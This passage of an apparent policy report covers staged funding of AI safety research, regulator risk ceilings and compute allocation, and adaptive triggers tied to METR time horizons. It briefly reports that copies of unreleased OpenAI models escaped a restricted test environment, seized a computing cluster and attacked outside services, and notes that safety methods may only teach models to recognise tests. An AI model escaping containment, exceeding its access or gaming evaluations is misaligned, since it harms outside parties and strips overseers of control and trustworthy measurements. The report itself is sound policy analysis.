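In the last row, the funder should pay for the next stage even though it expects the finished project to do harm on average. The funder would stop if the results were bad, so it would never complete a harmful project. Roberts and Weitzman compare this to a seismic survey for oil. A well may lose money on average, but a cheap survey can be worth buying because the company will drill only if the results are encouraging.

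This is a strong argument for starting uncertain projects, and a funder could misuse it to justify almost anything. The argument holds only if the funder stops when the results are poor. A funder that always finished what it started would lose an average of 20.4 on the project in the last row. The formula also assumes that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost and that the funder reviews the project continuously. If a safety programme spends most of its money before it produces informative results, the gates come too late to help, and the funder should require an expected benefit close to the full cost.

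### Running pilots in parallel

Trying programmes one at a time saves money but takes longer than funding several at once and choosing between them later. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, the RAND economist Richard Nelson (1959) found that the case for parallel funding is clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. The early stages also have to remove much of the uncertainty, or the funder will have paid for several programmes and still be unable to choose.

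In the example, running both pilots at once is worth 15.0, slightly less than the 15.2 from running the long shot first. But if each round of pilots shrinks later payoffs by 10%, as in the regulator's study, running both at once is worth 13.1 and running the long shot first is worth 12.7. The two plans are equally valuable when each round shrinks later payoffs by about 3%. Safety researchers often study models that developers will replace within a year, so a delay of several months could easily reduce payoffs by more than that.

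Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, concludes that a funder should try more approaches at once when the possible benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. For example, if success is worth 100 and each attempt costs 2, a funder should pay for 16 independent attempts when each has a 10% chance of success, but only 5 when each has a 50% chance. If success is worth 1,000 instead, the funder should pay for 38 attempts with a 10% chance each.

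These numbers apply only if the attempts fail for different reasons. Sixteen teams testing variations of one idea may all fail for the same reason, so a funder that wants the benefit of parallel work has to look for approaches that rest on different premises.

### Evidence from other fields

Grants to small American companies provide good evidence about the early stages of funding. In *Financing Innovation*, Sabrina Howell (2017) studied a Department of Energy programme that gives companies about $150,000 in a first phase and lets the winners compete for about $1 million in a second. Officials rank the applicants, so Howell could compare companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. A first-phase grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital and increased its patents and revenue, while the much larger second-phase grants had much smaller effects.

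Howell attributes the early effect mostly to prototypes. The first grant let a company show that its technology worked, which private investors needed to know. This fits Nelson's argument that cheap early work is valuable when it removes a lot of uncertainty. Howell's results don't show that second phases are wasteful in general, since some of the best first-phase companies may have found private money and not applied again. Howell also didn't compare staged grants with a single large grant.

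Tolerance of early failure matters too. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared American life scientists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people instead of projects, for several years at a time, and is forgiving at the first review. Grants from the National Institutes of Health have more specific goals and are harder to renew after disappointing results. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with ordinary grants. They also produced more papers that attracted little attention, as one would expect of people taking risks. The institute did not choose its scientists at random, so some of the difference may come from talent or the amount of money.

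The two findings are compatible if gates differ in how often they reject a sound idea. Suppose the long shot's pilot detects a sound idea only half the time. The pilot is then worth 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 3. After a failure, the chance that the idea is sound falls from 10% to about 5.3%, and a second, independent pilot is worth 0.6. After two failures, a third pilot would lose money on average. The funder should therefore fund a second pilot if the first fails, but stop if the second also fails. If the pilot never missed a sound idea, the funder should stop after the first failure.

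AI safety funders can use the general advice from this evidence, but they can't assume the effects will be the same size. A small company's prototype either works or doesn't, and investors risk their own money on their judgement. Safety research has no comparable market, and a method that stops models from misbehaving in a test may only have taught them to recognise the test. A gate based on test scores could then reward the wrong teams. Citations are also a poor measure of risk reduction. A forgiving five-year grant may be too slow if the systems under study change every few months, although this would be less of a problem for work on basic theory.

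### Two British programmes

Two public programmes in Britain divide the risks of funding safety research in different ways. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government body that pays for speculative research, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would use a mathematical model of the world to check whether another AI system's actions were safe. The original design separated work on the mathematical tools, the machine learning and the real-world applications.

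Building a gatekeeper resembles the projects that Roberts and Weitzman modelled, because a gatekeeper is of little use until most of its parts work. Good tools without machine learning might be too slow, and neither would matter much without an application somebody wanted. The most valuable funding gates would come before the most expensive parts and test the assumptions that all the parts share.

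The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads with partners in government, industry and philanthropy, is closer to Nelson's parallel approach. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026, new partners including OpenAI and Microsoft had helped raise the total to £27 million, and the institute had announced about 60 projects in eight countries. Some of these can still be useful even if most fail.

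The institute planned a second round for the summer of 2026. A second round can act as a stage gate if reviewers use what they learned from the first. Only a few months separated the two, so most of the first projects could have had little to report. Reviewers could still use the second round to fill gaps in the first portfolio, for example by favouring approaches that few teams had tried.

### Learning first, then developing

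The funders in these models know roughly how much a success would be worth. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) instead asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how productive safety research is. In the model, an AI lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and doing safety research. The regulator wants to keep two promises. A *risk ceiling* limits the monthly risk of a catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control over AI). A *development deadline* limits how late each level of capability may arrive, since a rival might otherwise take the lead.

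The danger at any moment is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

*F* is the capability of the best model and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The *h* term is the danger of operating a model with that capability, and the *k* term is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Raising *S* by about 0.69 halves both dangers.

Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months. The deadline allows another 12, so development may last 30 months. The shortest time in which the lab could comply with the ceiling follows in three steps:

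1. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would create a danger about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing the danger by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. With all of the lab's computing power on safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months. Before rounding, the total is 17.2 months.

The 17.2 months fit within 30, but if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would not be enough and no policy could keep both promises.

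The 17.2 months also leave no computing power for development. Gan therefore proposes a policy called *learn-then-replay*. For the first 12 months, the lab stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the lab puts the rest into safety research. This policy fulfils both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work.

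At the 69% level, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of the lab's services over five years. The 13% figure understates the sacrifice, because customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is small only because services grow so fast that most of their value comes later.

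Better evidence about safety research would make it possible to keep the promises while losing fewer services. If a regulator could rule out research productivity below the assumed level, it could shorten the initial learning to 7.5 months and leave some computing power for customers throughout the later development. The loss would fall from 13% to 4.1% of five-year services. Some of this reduction comes from a smaller margin of safety. At the assumed productivity, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2% under the stricter plan.

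### How far to trust the figures

The scenario's main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says the resulting numbers "are not estimates". The group put the chance of catastrophe at 75% in its worked example. Gan notes that other forecasters gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5% to 10%. The 57% and 69% thresholds would stay the same with a lower starting risk only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

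The assumed productivity of safety research has an even weaker basis. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of independent risk assessments and government limits would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to achieve it. Nobody has measured this rate, and anyone who thought the assessments would work mainly by blocking dangerous releases would get a lower one from the same forecast.

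Learn-then-replay also depends on knowledge from early models protecting later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, the policy would require safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. The model also assumes that the lab obeys, that outsiders can measure the danger, and that computing power keeps growing during the pause. The method is the most dependable part of the paper. A regulator can use it to replace any of these figures with its own and check whether it can still keep its promises.

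### Committing before the safety technology is known

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a regulator that has no ceiling to keep and instead tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe while limiting both delay and the services that customers lose. The regulator must choose one fixed division of computing power without knowing which of 13 safety technologies it faces. Some are more productive than others, some produce knowledge that fades, and in three, safety work also makes models more capable.

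The regulator chooses by minimax regret. In the ten technologies where safety work has no effect on capability, its choice adds at most 0.28 percentage points of catastrophe risk compared with the best choice for a regulator that knew the technology. In the other three, the difference is much larger, up to 5.9 points with the paper's main budget if customers can use all the computing power freed when development ends.

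The difference comes from how much safety research the regulator can support without causing too much delay and lost service. If safety work doesn't affect capability, the regulator knows in advance how much of each a given division will cause, and roughly the same division is best whether safety research turns out to be strong or weak. If safety work also speeds up development, it causes less delay and less lost service for customers, so a regulator that knew this could have supported more of it. Learning whether this side effect exists would remove all 5.9 points of regret, while learning whether safety research is weak would remove none.

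Better evidence about productivity was very valuable in the earlier paper because it would change the regulator's decision, but here it would hardly do so. A regulator that has promised to stay below a ceiling must know how much research the promise requires. One that does the best it can within a budget will spend the money in much the same way whatever the evidence shows.

The low regret applies only to fixed divisions from a limited list, and Gan cautions that the exercise does not estimate the general value of measuring productivity. Regret can also be small even when the outcome is terrible. If the danger continues after development ends, the chosen rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe, but its regret is small because no other affordable rule does much better.

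A research funder could ask at an early gate whether a safety method also makes models more capable. This is often easier to measure than a reduction in catastrophe risk, since researchers can run ordinary capability tests with and without the method. The capability gain relaxes the budget in Gan's model, but a funder worried about a race between developers might see it as a drawback.

The companion paper also compares taking computing power for extra safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In its main scenario, taking it from customers is better if they can use more than 63.5% of the lab's computing power once development ends, and taking it from capability research is better if they can't. But if capability research starts with more than 64% of the lab's computing power, it becomes the better source, because slowing it then causes little delay. Gan calculates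 from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers. That would favour slowing capability research, although the 73% also includes free users and the company's own use of its models.

### Spending now or later

Both papers mostly favour early safety research, because knowledge gained early protects everything that follows. In the companion paper, devoting a constant share of the lab's computing power to safety, with customers making the sacrifice, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. For the same sacrifice, starting with more than a third of computing power on safety and reducing that share as models improve lowers the chance to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, this early plan lowers it to 14%.

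The main argument for waiting is that better models may make safety research more productive. Early findings may also concern systems no longer in use when the danger is greatest. Gan tests both ideas in a paper on ceilings by asking when a lab should take a 12-month pause for safety research.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Share of early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
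|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both arguments hold, and even then it adds about 3 points. Surprisingly, tripling productivity doesn't justify any delay by itself, because a year of intensive research already removes nearly 90% of later danger in this model. More productive research therefore has little left to remove.

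A foundation with a small budget is in a different position because its grants are far from that limit. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the second half of the rise in capability. A grant at the midpoint can therefore protect against only three quarters of the danger that a grant at the start could. If early knowledge keeps its value, later research must be about a third more productive to make up for this. If early knowledge fades, a smaller improvement is enough. Many researchers expect AI assistants to speed up their work by more than a third, so a small funder can reasonably save some of its money for later.

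However, a funder may not have to choose between running a pilot now and waiting. Suppose that better tools will double the long shot's chance of success from 10% to 20% next year. A pilot is worth 8 today and 18 next year, so a funder that can pay for only one should wait, unless next year's result has more than a 50% chance of coming too late. A funder that can pay for two should run one now and, if it fails, another next year. That plan is worth 24.2, assuming that a failure now would be due to today's weaker tools and not a flaw in the idea.

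## Planning policy changes in advance with signposts and triggers

A funder can write its stage gates into a grant before the research starts. A government can similarly decide in advance what it would have to observe before replacing one rule with another. Much of the experience with this kind of planning comes from flood protection, because engineers have to design barriers and dykes to last for decades without knowing how far the sea will rise.

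### Drawing a pathway map

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, describe a planning method and try it out on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Like robust decision making, it looks for policies that work in many futures, but it also deals with the order and timing of actions. It has eight steps:

1. Planners define success in terms they can measure. For the Rhine delta, it meant no floods for 100 years and a shortage of fresh water about once a decade at most.
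2. They compare this target with what would happen in several possible futures if nobody adopted a new policy.
3. They list actions that could close the gap, such as storing more water in the IJsselmeer, a large lake, or helping farmers to use less.
4. For each action, they find the *tipping point*, the conditions under which it would no longer meet the target. They then estimate when each future would bring those conditions about. A rough answer, such as 40 to 60 years, is enough. Existing Dutch policy would last for about 30 years, and modest improvements would add about ten.
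5. They join the actions into pathways, so that another action takes over when one reaches its tipping point. The result looks like a metro map, with stations where planners can change lines.
6. They pick a few preferred pathways, usually two to four, to suit people with different views of the future.
7. They choose *signposts*, the quantities to monitor, and *triggers*, the values at which a prepared action must start.
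8. They write a plan that separates what to do now, what to do now only to keep later actions possible, and what can wait.

The government then carries out the first actions and monitors the signposts. If the assumptions behind the plan fail, it reassesses the whole plan.

In a sample map by Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can choose from four replacements. Two would work for the next 100 years in every future considered, and a third would last only about five years. The fourth would work for 100 years in every future except one. Planners who choose it take a risk, but they know which future would force them to change policy and which policies they could switch to.

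A map can also show which choices rule out others. If the Dutch government protected the land around the IJsselmeer with bigger pumps and kept the lake at its present level, it could no longer store extra water by raising the lake.

The trigger has to come before the tipping point by at least the time it takes to prepare the new action. If a replacement takes ten years to build and the government doesn't start until the old defence fails, people will go ten years without adequate protection.

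Planners have used the method widely. In a talk covered by Maven's Notebook in *Using an adaptation pathways approach to explore the solution space*, Marjolijn Haasnoot described a review of 230 case studies and said that roughly 40% had informed real policy. This shows that governments find the method usable, but not that it gives better results than other methods. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a planning method works by watching a single plan unfold with no competing plan for comparison.

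### The Thames Estuary plan

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan is one of the best precedents because it is old enough to have been revised. It covers London's tidal flood defences, which protect 1.42 million people. The most important of these is the Thames Barrier, which closes against dangerous tides.

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the plan in 2012. It decided at once on the work until 2035, which its *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme* lists as maintaining and improving the existing defences, setting aside land that later defences will need, influencing local plans and monitoring the estuary. The agency deferred raising flood walls and choosing what should follow the present barrier. It checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, as it explains in *Taking an adaptive approach*.

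The first full update came out in April 2023. The table draws on the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning that work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's long-term future | By 2050 | By 2040 |
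| Have the chosen option working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Options for the barrier | Two favourites | All still open |

The sea was rising at about the rate in the original plan, according to London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), so none of these changes came from a faster rise than expected. The upstream date moved because the barrier was closing more often. In *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the agency explains that frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the barrier open on more tides.

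The other dates moved because the agency had underestimated lead times. It brought the barrier decision forward by ten years to leave enough time for planning and approval. The downstream deadline stayed at 2040, but planning takes 10 to 15 years, so it has to start between 2025 and 2030 rather than in 2035.

The agency had tracked sea level closely, but the number of closures and the speed of its own procedures did more to change the plan. It could notice this because it monitored more than sea level. Its ten-year review covered ten indicators, from sea level and river flows to the people and property on the floodplain, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021).

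The review also made the long-term choice less certain. In 2012 the agency favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 all the options had become more similar in their costs and benefits, so the agency kept every option open and will reassess them by 2030. Committing to either favourite in 2012 would have been premature.

The precedent has limits. The agency has revised planned dates, but it has not yet had to make the plan's most expensive decision. Sea level also rises far more slowly than AI advances. If an AI capability doubles every four months, it doubles 15 times between five-yearly checks, an increase of about 33,000-fold.

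### A small pathway map for AI

A regulator could draw a similar map for AI. The example below has three rules and uses illustrative figures. Its target is to prevent severe harm from systems that can carry out long software projects, including cyber-attacks, without human help.

| Rule | Tipping point | Signpost | Trigger for preparing the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting: developers release models freely but report test results and serious incidents | One release could do severe harm before anyone reacts | Length of the software tasks a model can complete | 7 to 27 hours, depending on the pace of progress |
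| Staged release: outside testers check each model while the regulator limits the number of users | The tests miss too many harmful systems | Share of deliberately faulty systems that the tests catch | 59% |
| Hold: developers keep their most capable models off the market until they have new evidence of safety | People can get equally capable models elsewhere | Time by which freely available models lag behind those on hold | 12 months |

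The 59% comes from the worked example. With a 0.3 chance of harm, a study was better than an immediate restriction only if it caught at least 44% of harmful systems. If developers' growing familiarity with the tests lowers the catch rate by 10 percentage points a year, and the hold takes 18 months to prepare, the rate will fall by 15 points before the hold is ready, so preparation must start when the rate reaches 59%.

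The third trigger works the same way. If freely available models are 12 months behind the most capable ones, the public will have a model as capable as today's best in about a year. A government that needs a year to strengthen hospitals and power grids against attack therefore has to start when the lag falls to 12 months.

The map also needs triggers for relaxing rules, since restrictions can be as hard to reverse as permissions. The regulator might lift the hold once the tests had caught at least 75% of faulty systems for six months. The triggers for imposing and lifting the hold should be some distance apart, or small measurement errors would switch the rule on and off.

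Advisers who disagree about the probability of harm can use the same map. An adviser who puts the probability at 0.1 would start with reporting, and one who puts it at 0.3 would start with staged release. They still have to agree on the signposts, but that doesn't require agreeing on the probability.

### Measures worth taking on every path

Some actions are useful whichever rule the regulator starts with, usually because they shorten the lead time. In the two-period example, suppose that each period lasts three years and the chance of harm is 0.2. The regulator permits the systems and learns after the first period whether they are harmful. If it then needs 18 months to withdraw them, harmful systems do half of their second-period damage. This lowers the value of permitting first from 50 to 35, which is less than the 40 from restricting first. If drafting the rule and hiring the staff in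 advance cuts the withdrawal time to six months, permitting first is worth 45.

Preparation is therefore worth 5 compared with the best policy without it. For a regulator that would permit first anyway, it is worth 50*p*, where *p* is the chance of harm. If preparing uses up 1, it is worthwhile for that regulator whenever *p* is above 0.02, and if the systems prove benign, the regulator has wasted only 1. People usually call such a measure *low-regret*.

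The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published 23 such measures in August 2026. A month earlier, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to build the means to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. The institute thinks that this automation is advancing quickly but that its effects and risks are much less certain. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, summarise the five criteria that each measure should meet:

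- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It is cheap, or has clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely.
- It does not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulatory body that somebody is likely to misuse.

Several of the measures belong on every path in the map. The institute wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. That money would help with all three rules. Better defences against cyber-attacks and engineered diseases would be useful even if human criminals were the only threat. Protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents promptly would supply data for the signposts at little cost.

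Other measures are harder to justify as low-regret. The institute wants Congress to ensure that the United States has enough electricity and data centres to stay ahead in AI. This is a reasonable economic policy if the risks are small, but if they are large, more computing power could leave less time to prepare for them. The institute argues that a larger American lead over China would provide more time, but that helps only if American companies would use it to be careful.

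Tighter export controls on chips and chip-making machines raise a similar problem. They could lead Chinese companies to build their own supply chains, and lifting the controls would not undo that. The controls might also make it harder to carry out another of the 23 recommendations, which is to use talks with China to agree on how to manage the risks.

These cases point to a gap in the criteria, which mostly guard against doing too much. None of them tests whether a measure would be enough if the danger were real, whereas minimax regret counts both doing too much and doing too little. Because the criteria favour cheap preparation over costly limits, a government could adopt all 23 measures and still have no rule ready to use. The criteria are good for deciding what to do first, but they don't help a regulator decide when to stop preparing and act.

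The sixth recommendation comes closest to a trigger. It asks the testing centre to write guidelines with risk thresholds and *if-then commitments*, under which a developer that reaches a certain capability or level of risk must take a stated precaution. But the institute does not ask the government or companies to commit to following the guidelines. Crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources towards safety and defence, so in Haasnoot and colleagues' terms the recommendation provides a signpost but no trigger.

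### How early must the trigger be?

If a signpost grows exponentially, a simple formula gives the trigger:

trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known signpost of this kind, the *50% time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a given model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software.

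Suppose a new rule takes 18 months to prepare and systems become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The 160-hour figure is illustrative, since nobody knows where the danger begins. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 4.5 times during the preparation and grows about 23-fold. To have the rule ready in time, the regulator would need to start preparing it when the time horizon reaches 160/23, or about 7 hours.

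Estimates of the doubling time differ. The Institute for Progress uses roughly seven months for software engineering, while Fist and colleagues give five months for cyber-security. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months on a stricter version of METR's measure that requires an 80% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024.

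| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Trigger for a danger level of 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 71-fold | 2.2 hours |
| 4 months | 23-fold | 7 hours |
| 5 months | 12-fold | 13 hours |
| 7 months | 6-fold | 27 hours |

The regulator could not currently use the last of these triggers, a time horizon of 27 hours, because it would not know when models had reached it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

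METR's figures have already exceeded the 7-hour trigger. They were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's later figures do not help much, because it described those from June 2026 as not robust.

From 12 hours in February 2026, models' time horizon would reach 160 hours in May 2027 if it doubled every four months, or in April 2028 if it doubled every seven. If a government began preparing a rule in October 2026 and needed 18 months, the rule would take effect in April 2028, just in time at the slower pace and 11 months late at the faster one.

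### Choosing a trigger when the pace is disputed

A regulator that doesn't know the doubling time can compare the two possible mistakes. Waiting for 27 hours makes the rule about 7.7 months late if progress is fast, while acting at 7 hours makes it 13.5 months early if progress is slow. In the worked example, a harmful system does three times as much harm as a benign one does good. If the same ratio applies to each month of error, being 7.7 months late is as bad as being 23 months early. The regulator should then use the 7-hour trigger unless it is more than about 63% sure that progress is slow.

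The regulator can reduce the cost of acting early by setting one trigger for preparation and another for the final decision, as the Thames planners separated planning from construction. Suppose drafting and hiring take the first 12 months, and only the last six impose costs on developers. The regulator can then start drafting at 7 hours and put off the final decision until 57 hours at the four-month pace, or 88 hours at the seven-month pace.

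Both are far above 16 hours. Shortening the lead time lets a regulator wait for more evidence but moves the trigger into a range that METR's tests cannot yet measure. Longer tests would help, but they are expensive because someone has to establish how long a skilled person takes on tasks that last for weeks. Funding them would be a good use of a learning phase because the results could directly change when a rule starts.

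Until such tests exist, the regulator can treat the loss of a reliable measurement as a trigger. If it starts preparing when models reach 16 hours, an 18-month rule would be about five months late at the four-month pace and five months early at the seven-month pace. That error is tolerable for a rule that needs no further data.

The trigger also has to allow for the longest possible gap between the regulator's checks. With a four-month doubling time and an 18-month lead time, checking every three months lowers the trigger from 7 hours to about 4. Checking once a year lowers it to less than an hour, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from the signpost.

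The exact danger level matters less than one might expect, because time horizons double every four to seven months. If the true level is 80 hours instead of 160, the regulator has lost only one doubling. In March 2026, METR corrected its method and lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, which is equivalent to little more than a month of progress at the faster pace. A year-long study to refine the threshold by a factor of two could therefore take more time than it saves.

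A change in the pace would do more damage. If AI systems take over more of the research, each doubling may be quicker than the last. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time horizon would then grow about 51-fold in 18 months instead of 23-fold, and the trigger would fall to about 3 hours. The Institute for Progress reports conflicting evidence on whether this has started. Anthropic's own measurements suggest that its Mythos models are on a higher trend, but measurements by Epoch AI, an independent research group, showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

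Forecasters can help by saying in advance what they would conclude from a given result. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten people with strong forecasting records estimated the probability that progress would speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. A regulator could ask its advisers the same kind of question about each signpost. A signpost, like a study, has no value to an adviser who would make the same recommendation whatever the result.

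### Triggers and updates in AI law

Most AI rules allow for change but don't specify what should cause it. Kolt and colleagues compared four prominent frameworks, none of which identifies the information that would lead to a change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its risk framework a "living document" and reviews it regularly. China issued interim measures on generative AI, which a later law may replace. A US president can change an executive order at will, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act is hard to amend as a whole, but it includes procedures for changing some key provisions.

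A *review clause* requires or allows officials to reconsider a rule. It is better than nothing, but officials who disagree about AI will probably still disagree at the review. Agreeing on a trigger settles part of the argument before anyone knows which side the trigger will favour.

An *updatable definition* helps when a rule is sound but the systems it covers have changed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Like the cost threshold in SB 1047, this figure could become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Reuel and Undheim (2024) make that objection in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, and add that developers may keep their models just below the threshold and that the Act has no provision for updating it. That last claim seems too strong, since Kolt and colleagues list delegated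 acts as one way the Act can adapt. These let the European Commission change parts of a law without passing a new one.

Lawmakers can also define the systems a rule covers by their capabilities. According to the Institute for Progress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would cover unreleased models with a demonstrated ability to materially speed up or automate AI research. This is an if-then rule, because the duty to report begins once a model's ability has been demonstrated. Cheaper training would not make such a definition obsolete, but it is harder to apply than a count of computing operations, and a company could spend months disputing what "materially" means.

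AI companies hold most of the data needed for such a rule. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on AI agents, at the prices it charges customers. It published this figure voluntarily and says it plans to keep publishing such data. The Institute for Progress wants companies to share figures on how far they have automated their research, but opposes a law that would require it. A trigger based on those figures would fail if a company stopped publishing them, and a company close to the trigger would have the most reason to stop. A government that wants to use such a signpost should therefore make the reporting compulsory, even if only officials see the results.

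### Dangers that the signposts miss

Planners choose signposts based on what they currently think could go wrong, and they may be mistaken. Maven's Notebook describes an Australian utility that began planning because it expected to have too much sewage sludge to handle. Early discussions showed that the main risk was that regulators would stop farmers from spreading sludge on their land. A signpost that tracked sludge volume would not have detected this risk.

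AI policymakers have come close to making the same mistake. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by the risk of each use, so general-purpose models, which people can adapt to thousands of uses, did not fit. Reuel and Undheim point out that legislators could add rules for these models only because they were still negotiating the law when the models became widely used.

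METR's time horizon has its own limitation, because it measures how well one model does a task. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a restricted test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A regulator tracking only the length of task each model could finish would have had no direct warning about what many copies could do together.

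Kolt and colleagues see this as a reason not to specify every trigger. Rules written for specific contingencies are bound to leave some out, while an open-ended standard lets a regulator respond to unlisted dangers. They also warn against waiting for conclusive evidence, for much the same reason as Collingridge. They would let regulators act on interim safety test results where harm could spread quickly through connected systems. They argue that delay can multiply the damage, whereas the burdens of extra safeguards often just add together.

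This is persuasive for a temporary safeguard, but less so for a restriction that might become permanent. A regulator that can act whenever it sees fit may also put off acting indefinitely. The two approaches can work together if the trigger limits how long people can argue about a listed danger before the regulator must act, and a general power lets the regulator act sooner or address unlisted dangers.

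A plan also needs someone to look for what it has left out. The Dutch government has a "signal group" of experts who look for new climate evidence that might require changes to its flood plans. It assesses those plans every year and reassesses them fully every six. A similar group for AI would have to meet every month or two, and it would need to know about unreleased models, since the July attack happened before any release. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose such an incident.

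## Whether a learning phase ends in a decision

A trigger achieves nothing if officials reach it and then ask for another study. Critics of studying first think this happens so often that "study first" amounts to "permit". Their argument has three premises:

1. Evidence about a new technology is never complete.
2. People who gain from delay can therefore always ask for more of it.
3. Companies go on deploying the technology in the meantime.

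The first premise is true, but a regulator doesn't need complete evidence. In the worked example, one clear test result lowers the chance of harm from 0.3 to 0.097, well below the 0.25 threshold for permitting the systems. Gaps in the evidence cause endless delay only if nobody has said in advance how much evidence is enough.

The other two premises depend on which rule applies during the study. If the systems are on the market, their developers gain from delay. If the regulator has restricted them, the third premise is false, and delay benefits competitors and people who oppose the technology altogether. These groups can always ask for more evidence of safety, so the critics' objection also applies in reverse, and a temporary restriction may never end.

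The worked example uses illustrative figures to show the loss from each failure. It divides the time in which the systems produce benefits and harms into ten equal parts. The study takes one part, as before, but the regulator may take longer to act on the results and learns nothing more while it waits.

| Parts that pass before a decision | Value if systems are restricted meanwhile | Value if systems are on the market meanwhile |
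|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 27.2 |
| 3 | 21.6 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 14 | 4 |
| 6 | 10.2 | −1.8 |
| 10 (no decision) | −5 | −25 |

In the last row, the regulator's payoff is 0 for restricting or −20 for permitting, minus the study's fee of 5. If the systems have to stay on the market during the study and there is more than a 52% chance that the regulator never decides, it should restrict them today.

An adviser who puts the chance of harm at 0.2 has the opposite worry, that the regulator will never lift the restriction. For this adviser, permitting today is worth 20 and studying under a restriction is worth 41.8. But if the chance of a permanent restriction is more than 47%, the adviser should prefer to permit today. Both advisers could support the same study if they trusted it to end in a decision.

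### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments in Britain, calls the underlying problem the *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act on little evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave the public exposed. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

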